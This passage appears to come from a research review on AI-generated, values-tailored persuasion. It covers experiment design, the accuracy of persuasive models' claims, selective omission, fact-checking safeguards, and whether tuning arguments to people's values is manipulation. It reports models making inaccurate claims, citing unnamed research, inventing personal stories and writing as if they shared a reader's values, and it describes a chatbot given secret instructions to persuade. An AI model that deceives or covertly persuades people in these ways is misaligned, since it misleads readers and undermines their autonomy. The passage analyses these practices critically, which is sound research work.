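To answer all three questions, researchers could randomly assign people to one of four conditions: a conversation about an unrelated subject, a generic argument, an argument that appeals to the person's highest-ranked foundation (the matched condition), or one that appeals to the lowest. They could then compare the matched condition with each of the others.

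Participants should complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire some days before the conversation, so that it doesn't draw their attention to their values just beforehand. Software should then pick the foundation, and people who don't know which prompt the model received should check which values a sample of the arguments appeals to. Without that check, a null result could mean either that moral framing doesn't work or that the model didn't use it.

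The arguments also need to be equally informative. For school uniforms, each version could use the same three findings about cost, bullying and attendance, with only the moral premise changing. This would remove the largest known difference between the moral and generic prompts. A further group could use the information prompt without restrictions, to test whether the best matched argument is as persuasive as giving people more facts.

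However, comparing arguments based on people's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked foundations can make matching look effective when it isn't. Suppose that care arguments for uniforms work 2 points better than authority arguments for every parent. If most parents rank care highest and authority lowest, the matched group will do better on average even though matching contributed nothing. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the foundation for each person at random. To show that matching helps, they must then find that the advantage of care arguments over authority arguments is larger among parents who rank care highest than among those who rank authority highest.

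The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 16*σ*²/*δ*²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of their final ratings after allowing for their initial ones. The standard errors in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments imply that *σ* is about 16 points.

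| True difference between two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 8 pp | 64 |
| 4 pp | 256 |
| 2 pp | 1,024 |
| 1 pp | 4,096 |
| 0.5 pp | 16,384 |

The first row is roughly the effect of a persuasive conversation compared with no conversation, and the last is close to the average effect of personalization. A few hundred people are enough to show that a moral chatbot is more persuasive than no conversation, but detecting a 1 percentage point advantage over a generic chatbot takes about 8,000 people across those two groups, or 16,000 across all four. Researchers would also need to spread participants over many topics, because a result for school uniforms might depend on how well each moral foundation suits that topic.

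## Making the arguments accurate as well as persuasive

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts. Arguments from values need facts too. For example, a school's duty to protect children is a reason for uniforms only if uniforms protect them. The last of the five claims in the case for a generator is that its arguments stay accurate when the values they appeal to change.

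### What accuracy requires

Accuracy has four parts:

- Truth: each factual claim is true.
- Fidelity: each claim matches the source the argument gives for it.
- Fair selection: the chosen facts do not give a false picture of the evidence as a whole.
- Support: the facts are a reason to accept the conclusion.

An argument can pass any three of these and fail the fourth. Suppose researchers surveyed 40 schools about bullying before and after the schools introduced uniforms. Bullying fell in 24 schools, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 6. Most of the 24 had also started anti-bullying lessons the year they introduced uniforms.

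| Argument for uniforms | Fails on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "According to the local paper, bullying fell in 34 of 40 schools." | Truth | The paper misprinted 24 as 34, and the argument copies it faithfully. |
| "The survey shows that uniforms save families money." | Fidelity | Uniforms may well save money, but the survey did not ask about it. |
| "Bullying fell in 24 of 40 schools after they introduced uniforms." | Fair selection | It leaves out the anti-bullying lessons. |
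| "Bullying fell in 24 of 40 schools, though most of these had also started anti-bullying lessons. Pupils should therefore wear uniforms out of respect for their teachers." | Support | Less bullying is a reason for readers who value care. It does not show that uniforms teach respect. |

The failure of support in the last row is a particular risk for a system that changes an argument's values, because the system can attach a new moral premise to facts that were chosen to go with a different one. The definition doesn't cover the moral premise itself, since fact-checking can't settle a question such as whether a school's first duty is to protect its pupils.

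### How often persuasive models get facts wrong

The best data are on whether the claims in persuasive arguments are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 persuasive conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

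Two professional fact-checkers scored a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the program's at 0.84. The program and the humans therefore ranked messages in a similar order, but the program may still have misclassified some messages as accurate or inaccurate, since a program that scored everything 10 points too high would correlate just as well. The sample was also limited to messages from one version of GPT-4o.

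Accuracy was lower where persuasion was higher. The information prompt, the most persuasive of the eight, reduced the share of accurate claims in the two most persuasive models:

| Model | Other prompts | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

GPT-4o also made more claims under the information prompt, with more than 25 per conversation compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. At the rates in the table, 25 claims would include about 16 accurate and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones, while 10 claims would include about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones. Under the information prompt, people therefore received roughly twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones.

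In the most persuasive conditions, which combined the best model, prompt and training, 30.0% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. Conversations in these conditions contained 22.5 claims on average, about seven of them inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation. The 16.0% is lower than the 19% implied by the overall result, probably because it averages over conversations instead of claims, and the conversations with the most claims had the most errors.

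These rates are for models from May 2025 or earlier, and later models may make far fewer mistakes. But accuracy had not improved steadily before then. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which is over two years older. Error rates also depend on the task. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) notes that earlier checks on related persuasion experiments found little evidence of falsehoods.

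It is unclear whether the few claims made under the moral reframing prompt were more accurate, because the article compares the information prompt only with the other seven combined. Morally reframed conversations in the last experiment contained 2.1 claims on average. If 19% of those were wrong, as in the data overall, each conversation would contain about 0.4 false claims on average, a low number mainly because the conversations contained few claims.

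### Whether false claims persuade better

False claims might persuade better than true ones, since a model can make an invented statistic as striking as needed. Alternatively, the errors may be a by-product of having to produce many facts, because a model may run out of good ones and add bad ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation.

The researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points compared with the standard information prompt, but persuasion did not rise. Estimated persuasion was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = .157). Across all conditions, holding the total number of claims constant, the researchers also did not find that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion.

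The fabrication test is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction hardly changed what the model did. In a conversation with 20 claims, an increase of 2.5 percentage points amounts to one extra false claim every two conversations. Even if each false claim were quite persuasive, the experiment would probably have missed the effect. The comparison across conditions is also weak, because the researchers randomized prompts and models but not the number of false claims.

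There is better evidence that models can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. When the researchers further trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion stayed about the same.

False claims may persuade as well as true ones, even if they persuade no better. If each claim adds 0.30 percentage points of persuasion whether it is true or false, deleting the seven inaccurate claims from one of the most persuasive conversations would lower its 15.9-point effect by about 2 points. Replacing them with true claims would not lower the effect, provided that enough true claims exist.

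Readers are unlikely to filter out the errors themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a model with a record of good advice 67% of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the model with the good record 38% of the time and the one with the bad record 48% of the time. Arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage only when people were already confident of their own answer.

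The researchers had picked hard two-option questions, which people in an earlier test answered correctly 47% of the time on average. People may do better on subjects they know. But a parent who reads that uniforms cut bullying by a fifth will rarely get feedback on whether the claim is true.

### Errors in retrieved arguments

A system that reuses published sentences can still mislead. The Moral Debater cuts each claim out of the sentence around it, so "Supporters hoped that uniforms would end bullying" could become "uniforms would end bullying". A sentence may also be out of date by the time the system retrieves it, such as a newspaper's statement about what the law lets schools demand. Arguments from authority are especially prone to this because they often rely on laws and officials, which change.

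Some of the published examples contain visible errors. Alshomary and colleagues' individualizing argument against globalization includes a claim that supports the wrong side. It also mentions "various studies" that "depict globalization as a hindrance toward gender inequality". Taken literally, this means that globalization reduces inequality, which is a point in its favor. The argument names none of the studies, so a reader can't find out what they concluded.

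Every published sample also opens with the claim that "the crowd" raised four issues, although the sentences come from a newspaper archive. The system's template introduces this inaccuracy, which may matter to readers who value group loyalty because the wording suggests that many people share the view.

Alshomary and colleagues did not rate their arguments for truth. They acknowledge that they could not control the content that Project Debater supplied, but say they found no notable concerns when they read it.

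### Invented authorities and personal stories

A language model can cite research without identifying the study. In the authority and loyalty examples that Crabtree and colleagues published, GPT-4o cited unnamed research from Harvard and Johns Hopkins as evidence that social cohesion and order improve in societies with strong protections for transgender people.

Such research may exist, but the claim is hard to establish because societies with strong protections differ from others in many ways. Readers who respect authority may be persuaded more by the names of the universities than by the finding. Telling the model to appeal to authority makes this kind of error more likely, because it then has to name one.

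Earlier in the authority example, GPT-4o names three medical organisations that have guidelines supporting transgender health care. A reader could look these up, but guidelines on medical care have little bearing on the view the participant had just expressed, that transgender people deserve the same rights as everyone else, "no more or less".

The loyalty example, the story of a mother and her transgender son, may not be true. A door-to-door campaigner can tell a true story about a relative, but GPT-4o has no relatives, so it can only retell someone else's story or make one up. Its instructions asked for simulated stories, and the example doesn't show which it did. In a published conversation, it also writes "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", as if it were a fellow citizen who shared the participant's values.

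The article reports no fact-check of the chatbot's claims, and a standard one would miss many invented stories. Nobody can verify a story about an unnamed mother, so software that extracts checkable claims may skip it. A conversation with one true statistic and three invented stories could then score 100% for accuracy. A better rule for morally framed arguments would count any report of a particular event or study as an error unless it has a source. Hypothetical stories can stay if the text labels them clearly, for example by beginning "Imagine a boy whose parents cannot afford new trainers".

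### True facts that mislead together

Choosing facts by their moral appeal can distort the evidence even when every fact is true. Take an invented archive of eight sound studies of school uniforms:

| Finding | Studies | In a care argument for uniforms | In a fairness argument for uniforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less bullying | 2 | Included | Left out |
| No difference in bullying | 4 | Left out | Left out |
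| Poor pupils feel less conspicuous | 1 | Left out | Included |
| Poor families struggle to pay for the uniform | 1 | Left out | Left out |

Four of the six studies on bullying found no difference, but the care argument cites only the other two, so a reader will conclude that the studies consistently found less bullying. A stance filter removes the four because they don't favour uniforms. A moral filter may remove them too, since a sentence like "Incident rates did not differ significantly" contains no moral vocabulary.

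The fairness argument has a worse gap because it leaves out the price of the uniform, the fact that a reader who cares about fairness would most want to know. A generic one-sided argument might also omit the price, but it would not give the impression that fairness is a reason to support uniforms.

Advocates are not obliged to argue both sides, so a rule against all omissions would be too strict. A better test is whether a reader who holds the chosen value would feel misled after learning what the argument left out. A system can approximate this test by searching for the strongest opposing fact related to the same moral foundation and requiring the argument to mention it. The fairness argument could concede that blazers are expensive and propose that the school pay for them. The search may still find nothing, for example because no one has studied the question or the tagger misses the relevant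 sentence.

Another safeguard is to warn the reader. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a warning that language models may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue". A more specific version added that someone had instructed the model to persuade the reader. Such warnings can make people more careful, but a parent who reads one still won't know that the argument left out the price of the blazer.

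### Rewriting a fixed set of facts

A designer can keep the facts separate from the moral premise. Researchers or a retrieval system first assemble a set of checked facts. The model may then change the wording and the values, but not the facts.

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well models follow such an instruction. It introduces Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 persuasive texts in six languages. Four language models paraphrased human-written texts, made their persuasion subtler or stronger, or wrote freely from a short factual summary. The paraphrasing and rewriting prompts told the models to preserve the original content and meaning.

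Two trained annotators checked whether 400 of the English texts were faithful to the facts, were persuasive, and followed the instruction. Both annotators passed 88.2% of the texts on all three criteria and 97.7% on persuasion alone. About 9.5% of the texts therefore persuaded as requested but changed the facts, and these made up about four in five of all failures.

The researchers considered most of the changes minor, but whether a change is minor depends on how the text is used. In a separate check of 200 factual summaries, 91.2% were accurate, and one example of a minor mismatch was "Introduce the law!" becoming "The law will be introduced." That hardly matters in a study of persuasive style, but in a debate about school uniforms, the same kind of change would imply to parents that the school had already decided.

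If 9.5% of rewrites change a fact and the errors are independent, a set of five arguments, one for each moral foundation, has a 39% chance of containing at least one changed fact. The four models, which included GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were not the strongest available, so a current model may do better. But none of the prompts asked for a change of moral values, which may be harder because it requires a new premise.

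One set of facts cannot support every moral foundation equally well. A loyalty argument for school uniforms needs evidence that shared colours bring pupils together. If the set contains only findings on bullying and cost, the model has to leave that premise unsupported or invent support for it. The set should contain at least one relevant fact for each foundation that users can request, and the system should decline requests for any foundation that has none.

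Software that detects persuasive language can miss a slanted argument written in a calm tone, so it can't replace fact-checking. When Modzelewski and colleagues used language models to detect persuasion, F1 was about 20% lower on subtly rewritten texts than on human-written ones.

### Checking claims against their sources

An entailment check tests whether a source, if true, guarantees the claim that cites it. A language model reads both and chooses one of three labels. For the source "Bullying fell in 24 of 40 schools after they introduced uniforms", the results should be:

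| Claim in the argument | Label |
|---|---|
| Bullying fell in most of the schools surveyed. | The source entails it |
| Bullying fell in every school surveyed. | The source contradicts it |
| Uniforms reduce bullying. | Neither |

The third claim is the most tempting for a persuasive writer because it presents a change over time as an effect of uniforms. Checking only for contradictions would not catch it.

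Running the check in the other direction catches facts the model has left out. For example, if the approved set includes the fact that most of the improved schools had also started anti-bullying lessons, that fact should follow from the finished argument.

Entailment checks only test whether the source text supports an argument, so an argument that repeats a misprint from a newspaper source will pass. They also can't help with facts missing from the approved set.

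Retrieval with citations lets readers check the claims themselves. A date beside each source shows how old it is, and a link to the full article restores some of the lost context. But a citation may point to a real article that does not support the claim, so each citation needs an entailment check. Citations can also make a weak argument look well researched, especially to readers who respect the institutions named. The moral premise should not have a citation unless the argument is reporting someone else's view, because a citation would make a value judgment look like a research finding.

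### Choosing the most persuasive accurate draft

A system can write several drafts, discard those that are not accurate enough, and keep the most persuasive of the rest. If *A*(*a*) is the accuracy of draft *a*, *P*(*a*) its predicted effect on readers and *τ* (tau) the lowest acceptable accuracy, the rule is:

choose the *a* with the highest *P*(*a*) among those with *A*(*a*) ≥ *τ*

The next table has three invented drafts of a fairness argument for uniforms. Accuracy is the share of factual claims that a checker could confirm from a source.

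| Draft | Factual claims | Confirmed | Accuracy | Predicted effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10.0 |
| B | 12 | 11 | 92% | 9.0 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 100% | 8.0 |

Without a threshold, the system chooses A, which has six unconfirmed claims. With a threshold of 90% it chooses B, and with 100% it chooses C.

The designer could instead add accuracy, weighted by *λ*, to the predicted effect, as in the reranking score for moral appeal. This would select draft A for any *λ* below about 4.6. But with a weighted sum, a large enough predicted effect can make up for any number of errors, and a threshold prevents this.

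Correcting drafts may be better than discarding them. If the system deletes every unconfirmed claim and each deletion lowers a draft's score by 0.30 points, A falls to 8.2, B falls to 8.7, and C stays at 8.0. The corrected B is then the best choice, with 11 confirmed claims and a score only 1.3 points below the original A's.

A percentage counts all errors equally, though an invented suicide statistic is much worse than a wrong date. A designer can add a rule that one serious error disqualifies a draft. Omissions need their own rule, because B could score 100% without mentioning the price of the blazer.

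As with moral taggers, selecting drafts for persuasiveness can favor those with errors the checker misses. Suppose three of ten drafts contain a serious false claim and the checker catches two of them, so one of the eight drafts that pass is faulty. If the false claim makes that draft the most persuasive, the system will choose it every time. Generating more drafts can also let more errors through. Something like this may have happened when Hackenburg and colleagues chose the replies with the highest predicted persuasion, without an accuracy threshold. In open models, this lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. People should therefore check a sample of the chosen drafts as well as a sample of all drafts.

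### Convincing readers and winning by the rules

Checking whether the facts support the conclusion is the hardest part of accuracy to automate, and readers may not judge this reliably. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* compared readers' judgments with the results of debates under formal rules. The study used PERSUASIO, a platform where debaters take turns making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, conceding or retracting. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own.

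Thirteen students and three language models (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Mistral Medium) held 192 debates about government intervention in British health care, immigration and welfare. Each model debated alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team with retrieval. Crowdworkers then made 9,702 judgments about which of two debate excerpts was more persuasive.

Readers ranked all nine model versions above every student. Under the formal rules, students took five of the top ten places, including first, but readers ranked the first-place student only 15th.

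But the models still ranked above the students on average under the formal rules, though by a smaller margin. Their average position among the 22 debaters fell from 5 with readers to 8 under the formal rules, while the students' rose from 16 to 14.

The clearest pattern concerns the more elaborate systems. For all three models, adding the team of agents and retrieval improved the ranking with readers and worsened it under the rules:

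| Model | Readers: alone | Readers: team with retrieval | Rules: alone | Rules: team with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3rd | 1st | 4th | 13th |
| Grok-3 | 9th | 2nd | 12th | 14th |
| Mistral Medium | 8th | 6th | 2nd | 5th |

This suggests that retrieval does not necessarily make arguments sounder, although the study used it to supply political viewpoints and example arguments, not cited evidence.

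The formal ranking is a rough measure. Each model judged whether it had conceded, so a debater that rarely conceded could rank high with poor arguments. Nobody checked the debaters' factual claims, so a debater could also win with false ones. The study covered one topic and 22 debaters, and its researchers ran no significance tests on the rankings. The study still gives designers a reason not to use readers' approval to measure how well an argument is supported.

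### Whether facts and values compete

In an argument from consequences, facts support the premise about the effect, and values support the judgment of it. As a simple model, the strength of such an argument for a reader is

strength = belief in the effect × importance of the effect

where both run from 0 to 1. Suppose good evidence raises belief that uniforms reduce bullying from 0.3 to 0.7. For a parent who gives protection from bullying an importance of 0.9, the argument's strength rises by 0.36. For one who gives it 0.2, the strength rises by only 0.08. If this model is right, moral matching is mainly a way to decide which facts are worth presenting. The second parent might respond better to evidence about discipline.

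The model probably exaggerates how much people differ. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small average effect of personalization as support for theories that people respond similarly to the same message.

Appealing to people's values also can't replace giving them information, because people who care more about the truth may still not know what is true. *Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans’ belief in false news* describes an experiment with 2,009 conservative Republicans, in which the researchers presented accuracy as a conservative value, in keeping with patriotism and respect for tradition. Participants then said they valued accuracy more, but the intervention had no significant direct effect on how accurately they rated news headlines.

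In practice, facts and values appear to compete for space, given the low number of claims under the moral reframing prompt. This seems to result from how the prompt divides the conversation, since a single sentence can name the value that a fact serves. Hackenburg and colleagues' models did better when the prompt let them mix strategies freely than with the basic prompt, but they may have made little use of moral appeals, so the result doesn't show what deliberately combining facts and moral appeals would achieve.

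An experiment could test how facts and values combine by comparing four versions of the same argument. For school uniforms, one version would give checked findings on bullying, another a moral premise about protecting children, a third both, and a fourth neither. If the effects of facts and values multiply, as in the simple model, the findings should add more persuasion when the moral premise accompanies them. If the effects add, the findings should help equally with or without the premise. If the version with both persuades no better than the findings alone, readers probably supplied the premise themselves, and the system can leave it out.

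## When tuning an argument to someone's values is manipulation

An argument for school uniforms can be entirely accurate and still manipulate the parent who reads it. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions into three families: influence that bypasses a person's reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion. Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes as having transparent goals and respecting the other person's autonomy.

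The case that tuning is manipulative rests on three premises about the system:

1. It uses knowledge of the reader's values that the reader does not know it has.
2. It offers reasons because they work on that reader, not because anyone behind the system accepts them.
3. It changes the reader's mind by bypassing reflection.

Each premise fits a different definition of manipulation. The first makes tuning a hidden influence, the second a kind of trickery, and the third a way of bypassing reason. A critic needs only one true premise and the definition that goes with it, so a defender has to answer all three. Even if tuning is manipulation, it is not necessarily wrong. On a common view, manipulation is presumed wrong, but strong reasons can defeat or outweigh that presumption, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

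### Knowledge the reader does not know about

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A parent who receives an argument for school uniforms that appeals to loyalty can see the argument but not the profile used to select it. She may conclude that loyalty is the main reason people favour uniforms, not knowing that the school sent her neighbour an argument about bullying.

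The best defence of tuning an argument to someone's values without telling her is that considerate speakers do it all the time. A head teacher who knows a parent well starts with what that parent cares about. The abortion-rights canvassers in Kalla, Levine and Broockman's experiment did the same with strangers, after listening to them. In both cases, though, the listener knows what she has said about herself and can guess how the speaker is using it, whereas she can't guess that software has used her old posts to score how much she values purity.

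The first premise is therefore true of only some systems, and a designer can make it false by telling the reader. Alshomary and colleagues ask for this in their paper's ethical statement. They call using knowledge of someone's morals "a critical act" that developers should clearly communicate to the user. They write that any technology that aims to convince people should keep them informed of how it uses their information, to avoid manipulation.

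Disclosure does not answer the other two premises. Nagging and guilt trips are easy to notice, and people still call them manipulative.

### Reasons chosen for their effect

The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator judges reasons "not by their quality but by their efficacy". The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that persuaders in a democracy must not appeal to reasons they do not accept. By this standard, moral reframing is illegitimate whenever advocates appeal to a value they do not hold.

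The oldest reply comes from rhetoric. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca argue in *The New Rhetoric* that argumentation aims to win an audience's agreement and is therefore entirely relative to that audience. An argument has to start from something its audience already accepts, or it gives them no reason to change their minds. On this view, every argument for school uniforms is tuned to some audience, and one that appeals to obedience is tuned to people who value obedience, even when it is put to parents who don't.

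This shows that appealing to an audience's values is normal, but not that every way of doing so is acceptable. Perelman distinguished persuading a particular audience from convincing a universal one. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) explains that the universal audience depends on what the speaker thinks any "normal" person must accept. A school that would be embarrassed if parents compared their letters has probably aimed only to persuade. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that manipulation isn't excused just because some influence is inevitable. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

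A different reply is that sincerity does not require sharing the value. The philosopher John Rawls described "reasoning from conjecture", in which people argue from premises they do not hold to show those who do hold them what follows. He required them to say openly that they do not assert the premises. Schwartzman, a legal scholar, develops the idea and defends it against the charge of insincerity. *Motive Matters* describes a weak sincerity constraint that partly requires speakers to believe one could reasonably give their reasons significant weight. An advocate would meet that requirement if they thought custom was a sound reason for people who value it, but not if they thought it was nonsense that happened to work.

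A language model has no obvious convictions to be sincere about, so we have to judge the people who build and run the system instead. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation suits them better than one based on belief. He defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. People who run a system that writes a dozen drafts and sends whichever has the highest predicted effect fit this description closely. They are less careless if the system discards drafts whose facts do not support their conclusion.

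But someone can manipulate people even with sound arguments. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines a candidate who cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues well for them, and wins. Gorin thinks she manipulates her voters even if those policies are right and the voters have good reasons to support her, because she would have used bad reasons just as readily.

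### How advocates feel about borrowed values

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals who were concerned about the environment to imagine running a workshop for a more conservative group. Participants could open with a message in liberal terms or one in conservative terms, and 73% chose the conservative one. People were more likely to choose it the more weight they gave to effectiveness, while those who gave more weight to being true to their own values tended to refuse.

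Participants on average felt more integrity about the liberal message, whichever one they chose. Those who picked the conservative message rated positive feelings, such as sincerity, at 3.09 out of 5 for that message and 3.27 for the liberal one. Their negative feelings, such as dishonesty, averaged 1.28 for the conservative message and 1.16 for the liberal one, where 1 meant none at all. These differences are small and the audience was imaginary, so the study shows little more than mild discomfort.

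In their comments, two participants gave different reasons for choosing the conservative message. One said that a person can believe in the message's values without being a conservative. The other said that conservatives have no compassion to appeal to. Both would have sent the same text, but only the first seems to think it offers good reasons. A reader, or a program that checks the text, could not tell the two senders apart.

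Software could also remove the discomfort. Someone who would feel dishonest writing an appeal to purity may not mind selecting "purity" from a menu.

### Whether a moral appeal bypasses reflection

The third premise is the weakest if taken literally, because a moral argument works only if the reader thinks about it. Gorin's example is a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to religious voters. The politician relies on their reasoning, since they have to infer that he is like them and that this is a reason to vote for him. His fault is giving a false impression of himself. GPT-4o did something similar in Crabtree and colleagues' trial when it wrote as if it shared a participant's values. A system can avoid this by appealing to a value without claiming to share it.

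The premise is more plausible if it says that moral appeals make reflection worse by arousing emotion, but emotion alone does not make an influence manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may add no information, yet few people would call them manipulative. An emotion is more suspect when it is out of proportion to the facts, or when it leaves people less able to deal with those who disagree.

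Three experiments in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) provide some evidence of the second effect. The experiments had 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 participants, all US adults, who read about crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. Some read a moral case against the technology, based on harm, unfairness or lost liberty. Others read a practical case based on cost and inefficiency, or only a neutral description. The researchers also measured moral conviction, how closely people connect their position with their basic beliefs about right and wrong. The table gives differences from the group that read only the neutral description, in standard deviations.

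| Outcome | Moral case | Practical case |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the technology | −0.42 to −0.78 | −0.43 to −0.67 |
| Moral conviction | +0.16 to +0.55 | −0.10 to −0.20 |
| Share conceded to an opponent in a bargaining game (third experiment only) | −0.16 | −0.06 (not significant) |

The moral and practical messages were about equally persuasive, but they had opposite effects on moral conviction. The evidence on compromise is weaker. Readers of the moral message conceded less in a game with real payoffs and were more willing to support a politician who refused to compromise, but they were not significantly less willing to support one who would compromise. Anger and disgust rose after the moral messages but not after the practical ones.

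Kodapanakkal and colleagues did not match messages to readers' values, so these are effects of moral argument in general. A generic argument for uniforms that mentions bullying might have the same effects. Stronger conviction is not always bad, since it can lead people to take part in politics. But a parent who reads a leaflet about uniforms has not agreed to become less willing to compromise with other parents, and a school has little reason to risk this if a practical argument would persuade her just as well.

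### Four cases

Suppose a non-religious school governor tells religious parents that uniforms encourage modesty. If she says, "I don't share your view of modesty, but if I did, I would want uniforms," she manipulates nobody, provided she thinks the reasoning is sound. If she implies that she shares their faith, she is doing what Gorin's politician does. If she doesn't mention her own views, the case is harder to judge. Dowding's condition would forbid this silence, which seems too strict, because it would also stop an atheist from telling a believer what the believer's own principles imply. Silence seems acceptable when the audience has no reason to assume she agrees with them.

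Now suppose the system tells each parent: "Your answers suggest that loyalty matters to you, so this letter emphasises loyalty. Here is the general version." The parent can see what the school inferred about her, correct it if it is wrong, and check whether the general version also convinces her. She could do none of this if the notice said only that the letter was "personalised". Even with the fuller notice, the letter could still be manipulative if its reasons are bad or if it leaves out the price of the blazer.

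A third system shows parents both sides in terms of their own values. For a parent who ranks loyalty first, it might present the arguments that shared colours bind a school together and that the rule forbids clothes that express loyalty to a family or community. The second premise no longer applies because the system is not designed to produce a particular answer. It could still steer people if one side's arguments were much better written, and it could leave a parent unaware of what matters to everyone else.

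Alshomary and colleagues describe a similar purpose for the Moral Debater that avoids that last problem. They write that their long-term goal is to give two disagreeing parties a wider range of arguments that covers the morals of both. They do not aim to use an audience's morals to convince it, although their system could also be used that way.

The clearest case of manipulation is a campaign that infers voters' values from their posts and sends each voter one side of the argument without revealing what it has inferred. The campaign chooses reasons by their effect on the voter. Because each voter sees a different message, it is hard to notice what the campaign leaves out or whether its promises conflict. The method is no more honest when the campaign guesses a voter's values correctly, though a wrong guess can also backfire.

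### How well covert persuasion works

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue, whenever the subject fitted naturally, against the person's earlier view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

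| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval (pp) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The passages naming basic income were also shorter in the covert group, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Because the open argument was longer and more sustained, the experiment does not show that hiding an argument weakens it.

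The covert group partly noticed the persuasion. They were 0.13 standard deviations more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it. People in the open conversation had far less doubt about its purpose, and many of them still changed their minds. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to disclose tuning, though the experiment didn't test disclosing a values profile.

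Velez and colleagues did not match arguments to values. A campaign with hidden profiles, by contrast, would send complete arguments with an obvious purpose and conceal only how it chose them. The small effect does not excuse the attempt either, because someone who fails to manipulate people has still tried to. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures changes in attitude and neglects whether people consider the practice legitimate.

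### Law and company policy

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, but the ban is narrow. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and only if several conditions hold:

- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
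- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A tuned letter about school uniforms would almost certainly fall outside the ban, because the harm is too slight. Even a campaign with hidden profiles might fall outside it, since significant harm from one person's vote is hard to prove. The Act separately requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but this requirement does not cover telling them about a values profile.

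Data protection law also covers the profile used to tune an argument. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data that reveal such things indirectly, so a campaign can't avoid the rule just by inferring people's beliefs instead of asking. It is less clear whether a score for loyalty or purity reveals a protected belief. Moral values predict party only loosely, but a court could treat a person's moral outlook as itself a philosophical belief.

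The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, deals most directly with the hidden campaign. It allows personal data to be used to target online political ads only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. It also forbids profiling based on specially protected kinds of data, even with consent. Some scholars want broader protection. In 2025, Cass Sunstein proposed a general legal right not to be manipulated, which he applies to artificial intelligence among other things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

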